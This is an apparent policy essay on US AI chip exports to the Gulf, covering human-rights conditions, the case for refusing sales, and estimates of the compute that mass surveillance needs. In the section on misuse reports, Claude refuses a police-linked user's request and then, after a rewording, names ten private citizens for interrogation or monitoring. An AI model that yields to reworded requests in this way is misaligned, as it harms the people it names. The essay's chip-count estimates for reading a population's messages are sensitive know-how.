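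Politico reported on July 22, 2026 that some of the Commerce Department's own staff had warned of major security risks, including diversion to China, and that the White House went ahead anyway. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, cited that report in a letter asking the department for any analysis it had done (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She gave two reasons why the UAE might be a poor candidate for the A:5 group. It is the only member that belongs to none of the international export control regimes, in which governments coordinate their restrictions, and it has a long history as a transit point for controlled goods bound for China and Iran.

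In a letter, two House Democrats asked more directly what the UAE had changed in its conduct, especially toward China, to persuade officials that the risk had passed (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026). Both letters also pointed to the Emirati investment in the Trump family's crypto company. The White House denies any conflict of interest. The staff's analysis is not public, so outsiders cannot judge how strong its evidence was.

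Concern about G42 and Humain extends beyond Democrats in Congress. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told The National (2026) that it was hard to see how officials could approve the November 2025 sales, given the companies' ties to Chinese security services and the shortage of compute in the United States. He objects partly to selling at all, so conditions would not fully address his concerns.

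The July rule did leave some protections in place. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the EAR's end-use restrictions still apply and that exporters still may not knowingly deal in diverted goods. G42 may also come under closer American supervision. Emirati officials have indicated that it plans to become a US company with mostly American owners, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*.

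BIS's November 2026 rule on supplying compute to Chinese companies has since closed part of the remote-access gap. The rule also requires data centers to check whether people in countries of concern directly or indirectly own or control their customers, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). These measures cover who rents the chips and do not limit how many G42 can own.

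Qatar has so far not followed the UAE's terms, which Morgan Lewis expected to become a template for other Gulf states. Qatar's November 2026 agreement kept security conditions.

### What the conditions leave open

These conditions protect the United States from foreign rivals and disloyal partners, but they were not designed to protect people in the buyer's country. Suppose an Emirati security agency used a G42 data center to search the private messages of relatives of the people jailed for life in Abu Dhabi's 2024 mass trial. Customer screening would not stop the agency, because it is not Chinese. The chips would still be where G42 had reported them, and the model weights would be safe from theft. G42 could meet every reporting requirement truthfully, and the UAE could make its matching investment in full.

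A cap would not help much either, because it is meant to stop a buyer from training frontier models, and searching messages takes far less compute. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy acknowledge that tens of thousands of chips are enough for sophisticated intelligence analysis. An American operator might refuse the agency's business, but only if its terms forbade the work and it found out what the agency was doing.

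Removing Chinese equipment could even increase American involvement in surveillance. Part of the UAE's domestic surveillance system uses Chinese technology, according to the 2024 New York Times report. If the government replaced that technology to satisfy Washington, that part might run on American chips instead.

The surveillance risk that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy raise is that a foreign company might use the chips to spy on American citizens. They also suggest unrelated concessions that Washington could seek, such as an end to joint military exercises with China, support at the United Nations and lower tariffs. Their list includes limits on support for armed proxies that threaten regional stability, but not the treatment of Gulf residents.

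Someone who favors security conditions alone could answer that export controls exist to protect national security, and that every further demand uses up bargaining power Washington may need against diversion. The Carnegie analysts acknowledge that linking many issues in one negotiation has drawbacks. How serious these are depends partly on how much new oversight a human-rights condition would need. Microsoft already has the right to audit G42's use of its technology, and auditors looking for Chinese customers could also look for police surveillance. But those audits cover only the technology Microsoft shares with G42, and since July 2026 Emirati security agencies have been able to buy their own American chips without a license.

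## The case for human-rights conditions, and the case for refusing to sell

Rights groups object that security conditions do nothing to protect critics of Gulf governments, and they point to how those governments have already treated them. Human Rights Watch reports in *World Report 2026: United Arab Emirates* (2026) that an Emirati court in 2025 upheld the convictions of 53 human rights defenders and dissidents, including those jailed for life in the 2024 mass trial. SMEX, a digital-rights group based in Beirut, reports that the Israeli-made spyware Pegasus infected the phone of the Saudi women's rights activist Loujain al-Hathloul shortly before her arrest.

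Because of this worry, most rights groups want to attach conditions to the sales. Others who share it think no condition is reliable once a large data center is built in an autocracy, so they would refuse to sell.

### What the rights groups ask for

Some groups want human-rights checks before a sale. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *In the “AI race” human rights should not be left behind* (2025), a response to the White House's AI Action Plan, calls for investment in Humain to come with human-rights due diligence, a company's process for finding, preventing and accounting for harm to people's rights from its business. The Centre fears that the language model Humain is building could help spread smears and misinformation. In May 2024, *Bad for human rights and for business*, from the international digital-rights group Access Now, called on Amazon to halt its planned Saudi data centers until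 it had dealt with the risks to Saudis and explained how it would reduce them.

The groups usually appeal to the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should avoid causing or contributing to abuses and should address risks directly linked to their business relationships. The principles are not legally binding, but many companies, including Microsoft, endorse them.

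Such a test is easiest to apply to a product with one purpose, such as a phone-hacking tool, because an official can ask what it does and who will use it. An AI chip has no fixed purpose, so the official has to judge the buyer. A government that jails critics and lets no outsider examine its security services would probably fail the test if it were applied honestly, and the test would then amount to a refusal to sell.

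Officials who ban named uses can avoid judging the buyer as a whole. While the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Amnesty International (2023) criticized lawmakers who were ready to ban certain AI technologies at home but let European companies keep exporting them. Amnesty's principle is that a technology too dangerous for people in Europe is too dangerous for people elsewhere. The United States has fewer such domestic bans to extend to exports, so it would have to write most of its list of banned uses from scratch.

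Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (June 2026) calls on companies and states to stop providing AI for the military "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Less than a month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) let the Emirati armed forces buy AI chips without a license.

The effect of a ban depends on who defines the forbidden use. Human Rights Watch reports that in 2025 the UAE designated 19 people and entities as terrorists under overly broad laws and without due process. If a license banned "political surveillance", an Emirati agency could say it was watching terrorists. To work, a ban would have to describe the conduct itself, such as searching people's private messages when no independent court has found reason to suspect them.

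Someone also has to watch for violations. SMEX notes that no independent body oversees AI in the Gulf states, and it calls for transparency, strict regulation and a role for civil society and international organizations. It does not say who would inspect a data center or what powers they would have. Local groups could hardly do it, because according to Freedom House the UAE does not tolerate human rights organizations. The Saudi and Emirati governments have also blocked the Gulf Centre's website since 2015.

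Finally, rights groups want a remedy for people who have been harmed. Their most specific demands concern social media. In the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Meta blocks human rights accounts from reaching audiences in Saudi Arabia* (2026), 12 organizations protested that Meta had hidden the Facebook page of ALQST, a Saudi rights group, from users in Saudi Arabia at the government's request. Meta had restricted more than 100 pages and accounts in Saudi Arabia and the UAE since March. The groups asked Meta to restore the pages and accounts, to tell each user which post and law had caused the restriction, and to publish the governments' requests.

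Meta had told the affected users that it considered human rights before complying. A company can therefore carry out due diligence and still do what the government wants, which is why the groups also asked Meta to publish its assessments.

A remedy would be much harder to provide if the police had used AI on their own chips to identify someone. That person might never learn how the police found them, and the American seller would have no account to restore. The seller could offer compensation or press for the person's release, but only if it learned of the case.

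### Avoiding complicity and changing conduct

People may want these conditions to keep American companies from taking part in abuse, or to make Gulf governments treat people better. An essay from the Prindle Institute (2022), an ethics center at DePauw University, separates these two reasons in discussing trade with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. Ukrainians might be no better off if Russian soldiers lost access to Google's maps, but Google might still not want to help the invaders. The essay argues that the far more plausible reason to withhold trade is that collective pressure can do real good.

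A human-rights condition prevents complicity if nobody uses the seller's technology for the abuse, but it changes the buyer's conduct only if the abuse stops or shrinks. Microsoft's experience with the Israeli military suggests that a seller can end its own part in a surveillance program without ending the program.

In 2021 Microsoft and Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, began planning to move large amounts of intelligence material into Microsoft's Azure cloud. The unit then stored as much as 8,000 terabytes of recorded phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank in a Microsoft data center in the Netherlands. In May 2025 a review commissioned by Microsoft reported finding no evidence that the company's technology had harmed people in Gaza. The Guardian and two Israeli-Palestinian outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, exposed the program that August. Microsoft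 later concluded that the unit had violated its terms of service, and in September it cut off some of the unit's storage and AI services.

By then the recordings had apparently been moved. Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a reprint of the Guardian's coverage, reports that Unit 8200 seems to have taken them out of the Netherlands within days of the first report. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented, so it is unclear how much the move disrupted the surveillance. Microsoft's terms had ended part of its own involvement, but the Palestinians whose calls the unit had recorded may have been no better off.

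Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International, Access Now and other groups asked Microsoft to re-examine all its contracts with Israeli authorities, suspend any service that contributed to abuse, and end the relationship where necessary, according to Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025).

Lawfare concluded that private companies can hold "kill switches" over state surveillance. Microsoft had one because it controlled the cloud services Unit 8200 was using. No American company has a kill switch for chips that an Emirati ministry owns and runs itself, so in that case even the more modest goal of avoiding complicity depends on decisions made before the sale.

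A seller may also have to choose between avoiding complicity in abuses and changing the buyer's conduct. Leaving is the surest way to avoid complicity, but a company that has left has little to bargain with. To change the buyer's conduct, the seller usually has to keep offering something the buyer wants, which can mean helping a government that still abuses people. Two rights groups can therefore agree on the facts about Saudi Arabia and still disagree about whether to sell.

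Defenders of controversial exports often argue that refusing to sell achieves nothing, since the buyer will go elsewhere. James Christensen, a philosopher at the University of Essex, calls this the inconsequence argument. His *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* cites a remark attributed to the then Prince Charles, who was defending his appearance at a Dubai arms fair, that someone else would sell the weapons if Britain didn't.

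Christensen's *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* accepts that one supplier's weapons may do the same material harm as another's would have done. But it argues that a sale can also cause victims "expressed harms", which add to the total rather than replace harm that another seller would have caused. For example, a prisoner's family might suffer a further wrong if a democracy treated his imprisonment as irrelevant to a sale. This argument applies less clearly to AI chips than to weapons, because a data center has many harmless uses and its seller can say that the sale expresses no view of dissidents. It applies better when the seller knows about the abuse and has turned down a condition that would have cost it little.

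### Why some would refuse to sell

After Humain's May 2025 deal with Nvidia, the advocacy group Americans for Democracy & Human Rights in Bahrain (ADHRB) wrote in *US-Saudi AI Deal and the Dangers of AI Surveillance in Saudi Arabia* that Saudi Arabia "should not be allowed access to cutting-edge AI chips". ADHRB argued that the kingdom's surveillance of its own people showed it was not a responsible buyer, and that it had only unenforceable guidelines on AI.

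The general argument for refusal is that the seller has more control before delivery than after. A condition is a promise by the buyer, backed by the seller's threat to stop supplying. Before delivery, the seller can wait until it is satisfied. After delivery, the machines are in a country whose rulers control the police and decide which foreigners may enter, and those rulers can break the promise in secret. Advocates of refusal expect that a seller who found out would overlook the breach, because the alternative is to punish a partner that hosts American companies and invests in others.

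The July 2026 rule gives some support to the case for refusing to sell, because it freed G42 from security conditions that were only eight months old. If Washington gives up conditions that protect its own security, it may be even less likely to keep conditions that protect Emirati dissidents.

*Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) shares much of this distrust. It argues that unlimited chip exports would place a decisive technology "at the whims of autocratic regimes", and that no amount of American technology or investment will make Saudi Arabia and the UAE fully trustworthy. It warns that large data centers could "turbocharge" Gulf surveillance and cyber capabilities, and notes that both governments have spied on US citizens. It also warns that the US could become dependent on the region as it was for oil, which for decades pushed American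 presidents to cater to dictators there.

But they don't want to refuse every sale. They would let American companies build some data centers with partners such as G42, keep the largest and most advanced ones out of the Gulf, and sell Emirati companies only enough chips to train models a generation behind the best. Under this policy, a buyer would gain less from breaking a condition.

This partial refusal makes more sense as a response to military and economic power than to repression, because a cap set with frontier models in mind would still leave the police plenty of compute. Someone who opposes the sales for ADHRB's reasons would have to oppose the small ones too.

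The war with Iran has since given opponents of large Gulf data centers another argument. In August 2026, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, writing with Andrew Leber in Just Security, estimated that the war would probably leave a data center in the UAE earning less than one in the United States, assuming a six-month construction delay, 10% higher construction costs (excluding computing equipment), and yearly war insurance equal to 0.5% of capital spending. Refusing to sell would then cost American companies less than it seemed to in 2025, although Gulf governments may still build for reasons other than profit.

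In Congress, opponents mostly cite security and corruption concerns. In May 2025 eight Democratic senators, including Elizabeth Warren and Chuck Schumer, wrote to the secretaries of commerce and state, urging the administration to reconsider the deals (Senate Democrats, 2025). They warned that powerful AI could "supercharge mass surveillance" and said any deal should include "important guardrails on human rights". But they did not describe those guardrails, and they gave far more space to China and the chip shortage.

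Later efforts to block the sales focused even less on rights. In February 2026 Warren urged the Senate to pass a resolution condemning the chip exports to the UAE and calling on Trump to reverse them. Her speech concerned diversion to China, the Emirati purchase of a stake in the Trump family's crypto company, and the American startups and universities that needed the chips, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Van Hollen, Kim, and Slotkin Push for Vote on Senate Floor* (2026). When BIS granted G42 license-free access in July, she again cited the crypto deal and China, according to the committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026). She did not mention the treatment of people in the UAE in either statement.

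Warren and the Republican senator Jim Banks have also proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would require chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American businesses before exporting them to countries of concern. Warren counts the UAE among those countries. The Senate passed an earlier version in October 2025 as part of the annual defense bill. The act would hold back exports only while American buyers wanted the chips.

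Senator Chris Van Hollen has made a direct human-rights argument, but about weapons rather than AI. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, he opposed a $1.6 billion sale of military aircraft to the UAE because of its part in Sudan's civil war, and said Washington should use its leverage to end the suffering there. The UAE denies arming either side.

The grounds for objecting to a sale determine what would settle the dispute. If G42 cut its remaining ties to China and the Trump family sold its crypto business, most of the objections in Congress would disappear, but the people jailed in the mass trial would still be in prison.

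Washington will have another chance to refuse access or add terms when G42's license-free status comes up for renewal in April 2027. June Park, a Singapore-based political economist, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep that status without turning G42 into an American company. She told EnterpriseAM (*A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its*, 2026) that uncertainty over what BIS requires will last as long as Washington sees "commercial interest without evidence of risk". The deadline does not apply to Emirati ministries and security services.

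### Replies to refusal

Refusing to sell chips would also affect hospitals, schools and ordinary companies. SMEX criticizes Gulf governments but sees benefits in AI built in the region. Models trained on Arabic dialects could improve health care and education. They could also protect speech, since Western moderation systems often misread Arabic and remove legitimate posts.

Local computing matters because many of these users cannot rent it from abroad. Some Gulf countries bar banks and other organizations from sending data outside their borders, according to Computer Weekly's *Autocratic UAE gets democratic artificial intelligence*. Many of these organizations already run free models on their own machines, including China's DeepSeek and Qwen. Without American chips, they would still have AI, but over time they would have slower systems and fewer choices.

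In *As Trump Embraces AI in the UAE, Human Rights Fall*, foreign policy analyst Alexander Langlois proposes a compromise in which Washington would reject any deal that violated basic human rights standards but could still cooperate on low-risk work such as health care and urban planning. Health care is the better example, because urban planning can include the cameras and identity systems of "smart cities", which SMEX counts among the main surveillance risks in the Gulf. Even a hospital's chips could be used for other work at night, so the compromise is safer if an American company sells the hospital a finished service and keeps control of the machines.

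Some defenders of the sales say that Gulf residents care less about free speech than outsiders assume. The head of a political advisory firm, speaking anonymously, told Computer Weekly that free speech "is not an issue" in the UAE, where people want to get richer and live well. Many residents may well feel that way, but nobody can tell how many, because the country jails people for dissent. The executive also expected OpenAI's models to follow the local government's rules on speech, which weakens the claim that selling American AI spreads American freedoms.

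Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute also applies his warning about China to refusals to sell, and he objects to sorting buyers into democracies and autocracies. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argued in May 2025 that China could not yet make enough advanced chips even for its own needs.

Democracies abuse surveillance too. Israel holds competitive elections, but its military used an American company's cloud to store the calls of people in Gaza and the West Bank, most of whom can't vote in those elections. Refusing sales only to autocracies would miss this case, while banning mass surveillance by any buyer would cover it. A common rule would also help with allies in Europe and Asia. In *Silicon Sandstorms*, published by the London defense think tank RUSI, Tobias Feakin expected them to resent Gulf states getting the best American AI with "minimal conditions" while they faced scrutiny.

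Those who would refuse to sell can answer that abuse is easier to discover in a democracy. Reporters published what sources inside Unit 8200 told them about the Azure recordings, and Microsoft's employees and investors then pressed the company to act. A reporter who tried this with an Emirati security agency would risk prison, so the same license terms would probably expose much less abuse in Abu Dhabi than in Israel.

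## What frontier AI adds to the surveillance these states already have

Gulf governments were surveilling and jailing their critics long before they could buy Blackwell chips. The value of a human-rights condition therefore depends partly on what frontier AI lets a state do that its existing tools don't. It also depends on how much compute those added capabilities require, because a limit on chips can only prevent abuses that need many chips.

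### The tools already in use

Abu Dhabi launched a citywide camera network called Falcon Eye in 2016, and in 2018 Dubai's police launched Oyoon, which runs facial recognition on camera feeds. Recognizing a face takes only a small, specialized model, which several Chinese manufacturers build into their equipment. Saudi Arabia has a $200 million joint venture with one of them, Dahua, to make smart-city products, according to Rasanah's *AI Ambitions of the Gulf States*.

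Phone hacking gives the state access to private conversations. In 2016 the Emirati activist Ahmed Mansoor received text messages with links that would have installed the Pegasus spyware on his phone. The University of Toronto's Citizen Lab concluded that the UAE government was probably responsible, and an Emirati court later sentenced Mansoor to ten years in prison. In 2019 Reuters reported that a team of former American intelligence officers had broken into iPhones for the UAE. ToTok, a suspected spying app, offered easier access to phones because people installed it themselves.

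The war with Iran then brought a wave of arrests that required very little technology. Gulf authorities detained more than 1,000 people for expressing opinions about the war or posting images of Iranian attacks, according to an Amnesty International count reported in Infobae's *Amnistía denuncia la represión de los países del Golfo* (2026). The UAE announced at least 375 arrests between March 3 and April 8, and Qatar announced 313 in the war's first ten days. Bahrain moved to strip 69 people and their families of citizenship.

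The UAE has arrested people for sharing genuine footage of the war. Its attorney general divided one group of 25 suspects into those who had shared real clips of missile interceptions, those who had shared AI-generated or foreign footage, and those who had glorified "a hostile state", according to IBTimes Singapore's *UAE Releases Mugshots of 25 People Arrested for Sharing War Footage*. Emirati officials defend the arrests as a security measure. Noura Al Kaabi, a minister of state, warned that misinformation combined with AI could become a weapon, Al Shouk (2026) reported in *Fake news treated as security threat during Iran war, says UAE minister*.

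Police caught at least some of these people by checking their phones by hand. In CBS News' *Tourists, expats and influencers detained in UAE over digital content*, the advocacy group Detained in Dubai tells of a Filipina domestic worker who was arrested after officers checked her phone and found a photo she had taken near the Burj Al Arab hotel while waiting for work. *Gulf States* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) describes random police phone checks during the war and migrant workers who censored themselves.

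So a government can frighten a whole population with patrol officers and a vague law. But these cases mostly involved public posts, or phones that an officer could search by hand. Language models could add more where the state already has records of what people say and write, but nobody has time to read them.

### Reading what the state collects

Intelligence agencies can store far more than their staff can read. An analyst who searches the archive by keyword has to guess the right words, know the language and read the results. A large language model can read every message, recognize anger at a ruler in a sentence with no suspicious words, and combine scattered remarks to answer a question about one person. This could matter especially in the UAE, where nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners and police would otherwise need analysts who read Malayalam, Urdu, Tagalog and many other languages.

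The best-documented attempt to use language models this way is by Israel's Unit 8200, the agency that stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. The unit was training a large language model in the second half of 2024, according to three Israeli security sources cited in +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*. One source said the unit had used 100 billion words of Arabic, some of them from intercepted conversations. Unit 8200 built the model because existing ones handled formal Arabic but not the spoken dialects, and because OpenAI had refused it direct access. When the investigation came out in March 2025, it was unclear whether the army had started using the model.

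The unit was already using smaller models to transcribe calls and translate them into Hebrew, so that commanders in the West Bank could read raw intelligence without knowing Arabic or waiting for a language center. The models also picked out people who expressed anger at the occupation. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the models, combined with mass surveillance, had made arrests much more frequent. Lists of suspects kept growing, and one source said that sometimes a commander just "wants 100 arrests per month in his area".

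Those accounts are anonymous, and the army did not answer specific questions. Arrests in the West Bank also rose after October 2023 for reasons unrelated to software, so it is unclear how many arrests the models caused. The sources agree that automated reading produced more suspects than before and that soldiers could detain people on a vague suspicion. Gulf prosecutors also acted on very little evidence in March 2026.

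### What police AI did to protest in China

The most careful measurement of what AI does for an autocratic government is a study of facial recognition in China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records, including 28,023 contracts between security agencies and facial-recognition firms.

The economists could not simply compare places with more and less police AI, because police buy more of it after unrest. They used the weather instead. On days when protests break out elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain affect whether one breaks out in a given place, and no police chief controls the weather. The economists tested whether weather that favored unrest produced less of it where security agencies already owned more AI. In simplified form, their equation was:

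unrest = a × weather + b × police AI + c × (weather × police AI) + controls

A negative c means that police AI weakens the effect of the weather. With every variable measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average), the estimates were about 0.92 for a and about −0.23 for c. The weather's effect was therefore about a quarter smaller in a place one standard deviation above average in police AI. When agencies had bought both AI and cameras, the reduction was more than half, while cameras alone had no measurable effect. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no significant difference, so the result probably doesn't come from well-run places buying more technology of every kind. Police departments also hired fewer people the year after they bought AI, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks.

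In two of the four versions of the main test, the estimate for AI alone is statistically significant only at the loosest conventional threshold. Beraja and colleagues caution against concluding that China owes its stability mainly to AI. The percentages would not apply to the Gulf, where street protest is rare.

The study is still good evidence that AI can help a government suppress dissent. But that AI dates from 2013 to 2019, and running it does not take a data center full of GB300s. This weakens part of ADHRB's case against Nvidia's Saudi deal, because ADHRB's main example was facial recognition, which Saudi police could buy from China with or without American chips.

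### From proposals to daily use

Evidence about language models comes mostly from the companies that host them, which can see what their customers ask for. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) described accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, that asked the company's models to draft proposals for large-scale social media monitoring. The requests seemed to come from individuals, and IT Brew (2025) noted that the users had not put any monitoring into practice.

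Eleven months later, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described systems already in use. It covers surveillance operations that Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, disrupted between January and July 2026. In China, a religious-affairs intelligence unit that once had many teams of analysts had shrunk to one office, which produced thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. An analysis of 155,216 tweets by a unit linked to Iran's security forces named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. A Chinese user linked to a police academy asked for a report on potential troublemakers. Claude refused, but after the user reworded the request, it named ten private citizens for interrogation, close monitoring or similar measures.

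Two of the cases involve the Gulf. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account used to build a commercial platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf, apparently for Arabic-speaking government customers. Claude received about 25 posts at a time and returned each author's likely location, demographic group and political leanings. The platform was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no sign that anyone had used its later stages against real people. In the other case, Anthropic linked with high confidence an influence operation to UAE government officials. Its operator ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and compiled files on European lawmakers and journalists, and on UN experts who had criticized the UAE's conduct in Sudan.

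The clearest lesson for export policy comes from Mali. One consultant, working with the state intelligence service, used Claude to write the software for a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It collects calls and texts, recognizes a speaker's voice across different SIM cards and flags people who use encryption. An officer can enter any phone number and, without showing a court order, get a dossier written by a language model. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the platform kept running because it uses local models on machines inside the country.

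Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said AI was making surveillance cheaper but not fundamentally changing whom governments target, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). He also said some users moved to open-source models once Anthropic's safeguards got in their way. None of the surveillance operations used Anthropic's strongest models.

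Anthropic sees only its own users and chose which cases to publish, so its report can't show how common such systems are. Klein's claim about targets seems hard to reconcile with the Israeli accounts of ever-longer lists of suspects, but both could be right. Most of Anthropic's cases involved agencies hunting particular groups, such as Uyghurs or Iranian exiles, and making it easier to search for the same people doesn't change who is targeted. A force that will arrest almost anyone who complains can find more of them when reading what people write takes less work.

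### Naming anonymous writers

Many people who criticize a government online use false names. Identifying them used to take an investigator hours, so few critics were worth the trouble. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested how far language models remove that protection. The researchers collected 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, removed the names and links, and gave an AI agent with web search a summary of what each person had written. The agent correctly named 226 of them, or 67%, and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

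In a second experiment, the researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. They set the system to answer only when it was very confident, so that 99% of its answers were right. It still found 45% of the people, while an older statistical method found 0.1%.

The share of people the system finds falls slowly as the number of candidates grows. When it was allowed to be wrong one time in ten, it found 68% of people among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. The researchers projected about 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million. On the same trend, it would find about 36% among 10 million, roughly the population of the UAE.

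These figures probably overstate the danger to a careful dissident. Lermen and colleagues point out that people who link an account to their LinkedIn profile are not trying to hide. Everyone in the second experiment was also certain to be in the pool. Writers can also use language models to defend themselves. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) combined statistics on writing style with a language model to identify who wrote news articles, then used the model's reasoning to rewrite the articles so that their writers were harder to identify.

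A Gulf security agency would have phone records and identity databases that the researchers lacked. It might also tolerate more mistakes. An error rate of one in ten would be a problem for a prosecutor who had to prove the case in an independent court, but it matters much less to an agency that can detain all ten people and search their phones.

### How many chips it would take

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A country of 10 million people who each send 50 messages a day would produce 500 million messages daily. At 20 tokens a message, that is 10 billion tokens a day, or about 116,000 a second.

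The work would require 3.3 tokens a second from each of the 35,000 chips that the United States approved for G42 in November 2025. That is slower than a person reading silently, at about four words a second, and chips of this class process text far faster than people read. A speed of 1,000 tokens a second per chip is a modest assumption for a mid-sized model that processes many messages at once. At that speed, the job would take 116 chips, which would fill less than two of Nvidia's standard 72-chip racks. At a tenth of that speed, it would take about 1,160 chips, or 3% of G42's approval.

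A model that flags messages will make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one message in a thousand, officers would face 500,000 false alarms a day, and the agency would again have too few people to read them. The agency could have a stronger model check each flagged message along with 2,000 tokens of the surrounding conversation, which would add a billion tokens a day, a tenth of the original load. Better models would help most at this stage, because with fewer false alarms, fewer officers could watch more people.

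A government could do all this with models that anyone can download. The Gulf states also have their own Arabic models, including Noor and Falcon, which Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute developed, and Rasanah notes that Huawei's Saudi cloud business involves work with the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu. Unit 8200 trained its own model because spoken dialect was an obstacle. A Gulf agency with the same problem could collect its own recordings, as the unit did, and adapt an existing model to them. Adapting a model this way takes much less compute than training a frontier model.

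Caps on large clusters therefore do little to prevent this kind of surveillance. The Carnegie analysts' warning line of 400,000 H100 equivalents is more than a thousand times what the surveillance needs at the assumed speed. The job would probably also fit under the November 2026 threshold for supplying compute to Chinese companies. To prevent it, even a complete American embargo would have to keep a few racks of older chips from reaching a wealthy government. An inspector would also find it hard to notice such a small job in a large data center.

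### Whether calls, cameras and agents change the answer

A supporter of compute limits could reply that reading text messages takes far less compute than listening to calls, watching video or running agents that investigate people on their own. The table compares these workloads using the same assumed speed of 1,000 tokens a second for each chip. The workloads are illustrative and do not describe any government's plans.

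| Task | Assumptions | Tokens a day | Chips | Share of 35,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read all text messages | 10 million people, 50 messages each, 20 tokens a message | 10 billion | 116 | 0.3% |
| Read transcripts of phone calls | 10 minutes a person, 200 tokens a minute | 20 billion | 231 | 0.7% |
| Have agents investigate 10,000 suspects daily | 1 million tokens a suspect | 10 billion | 116 | 0.3% |
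| Watch 100,000 cameras without a break | One image a second, 250 tokens an image | 2.2 trillion | 25,000 | 71% |
| Have agents investigate every resident daily | 1 million tokens a person | 10 trillion | 116,000 | 331% |

Including phone calls doesn't change the result much. Calls must be transcribed before a language model can process them, and if one chip transcribes speech 100 times faster than people talk, the calls in the table would need about 700 more chips. That is several times the number needed to process messages but still a small part of one purchase. Mali, which is much poorer than any Gulf monarchy, already has a platform that captures voice traffic.

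Having a general-purpose model watch every camera all day would take most of the chips G42 is approved to receive. Police rarely need that, because a small recognition model, of the kind Chinese cities bought in the 2010s, can scan the footage and pass on only the moments that show a wanted face or a crowd. If it passed on one image in a hundred, the general-purpose model would need about 250 chips.

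The case for limiting compute is strongest for agents. An agent can use a million tokens to investigate one person, and the most capable models may produce tokens much more slowly than the table assumes. Even at the assumed speed, investigating everyone every day would take more than three times the computing power approved for G42, so a cap could rule it out for now. Investigating 10,000 people a day would still be possible, and that is far more people than any Gulf government is known to have put on trial for dissent. At the prices Lermen and colleagues paid, one attempt to identify the people behind 10 million anonymous accounts would cost $10 million to $40 million, less than a thousandth of what the Saudi crown prince said his country would spend on chips in the short term.

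A large cluster therefore adds most when a state examines every person closely and continuously. Over decades, that could matter a great deal if it made rulers less dependent on the loyalty of the officials and police who do this work today. It makes much less difference to the next activist whose messages a security agency decides to read.

The Malian case suggests that frontier AI may contribute most by helping to build surveillance systems. The consultant's platform runs on ordinary local models, but he used a frontier model instead of a team of engineers to build it. A company that hosts its own model can refuse that kind of work, though Anthropic concedes that its safeguards did not block many of the Iranian units' requests for surveillance software. A limit on chips would not have stopped the consultant, since he needed only a subscription.

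## Human-rights tests in export law and how far they reach AI chips

A cap on quantity does little to stop a security agency that can read a country's messages with a few racks of chips. An official who must approve the sale is a bigger obstacle, because they can ask who is buying and refuse even a small order. American law requires officials to consider human rights before some exports, but this requirement covers only some of the Gulf chip sales.

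The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) draws its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. One purpose the act gives for export controls is to carry out American foreign policy, "including the protection of human rights and the promotion of democracy". That language gives BIS a reason to restrict exports but doesn't by itself forbid any sale. The tests BIS applies are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which it can change without advance notice or public comment.

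### The general test

The oldest of these tests concerns police equipment. BIS requires a license to send "crime control" items, such as stun guns, batons, restraints and fingerprint analyzers, to most of the world. In 2002 only Australia, Japan, New Zealand and the NATO countries were exempt, according to *Crime Control/Human Rights* (2002), which BIS published under its former name, the Bureau of Export Administration. Under section 742.7 of the EAR, officials generally looked favorably on an application unless there was civil disorder in the destination or evidence that its government might have violated internationally recognized human rights.

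BIS rewrote that section in October 2020 with its *Amendment to Licensing Policy for Items Controlled for Crime Control Reasons* (2020). Instead of the government's record, officials now consider the risk that someone will use the goods to violate or abuse human rights, for example through censorship, surveillance, detention or excessive force. They must also apply this test beyond police equipment, to any item that needs a license for a reason other than short supply (controls that conserve scarce goods at home), if the buyer could use the item "specifically to violate or abuse human rights".

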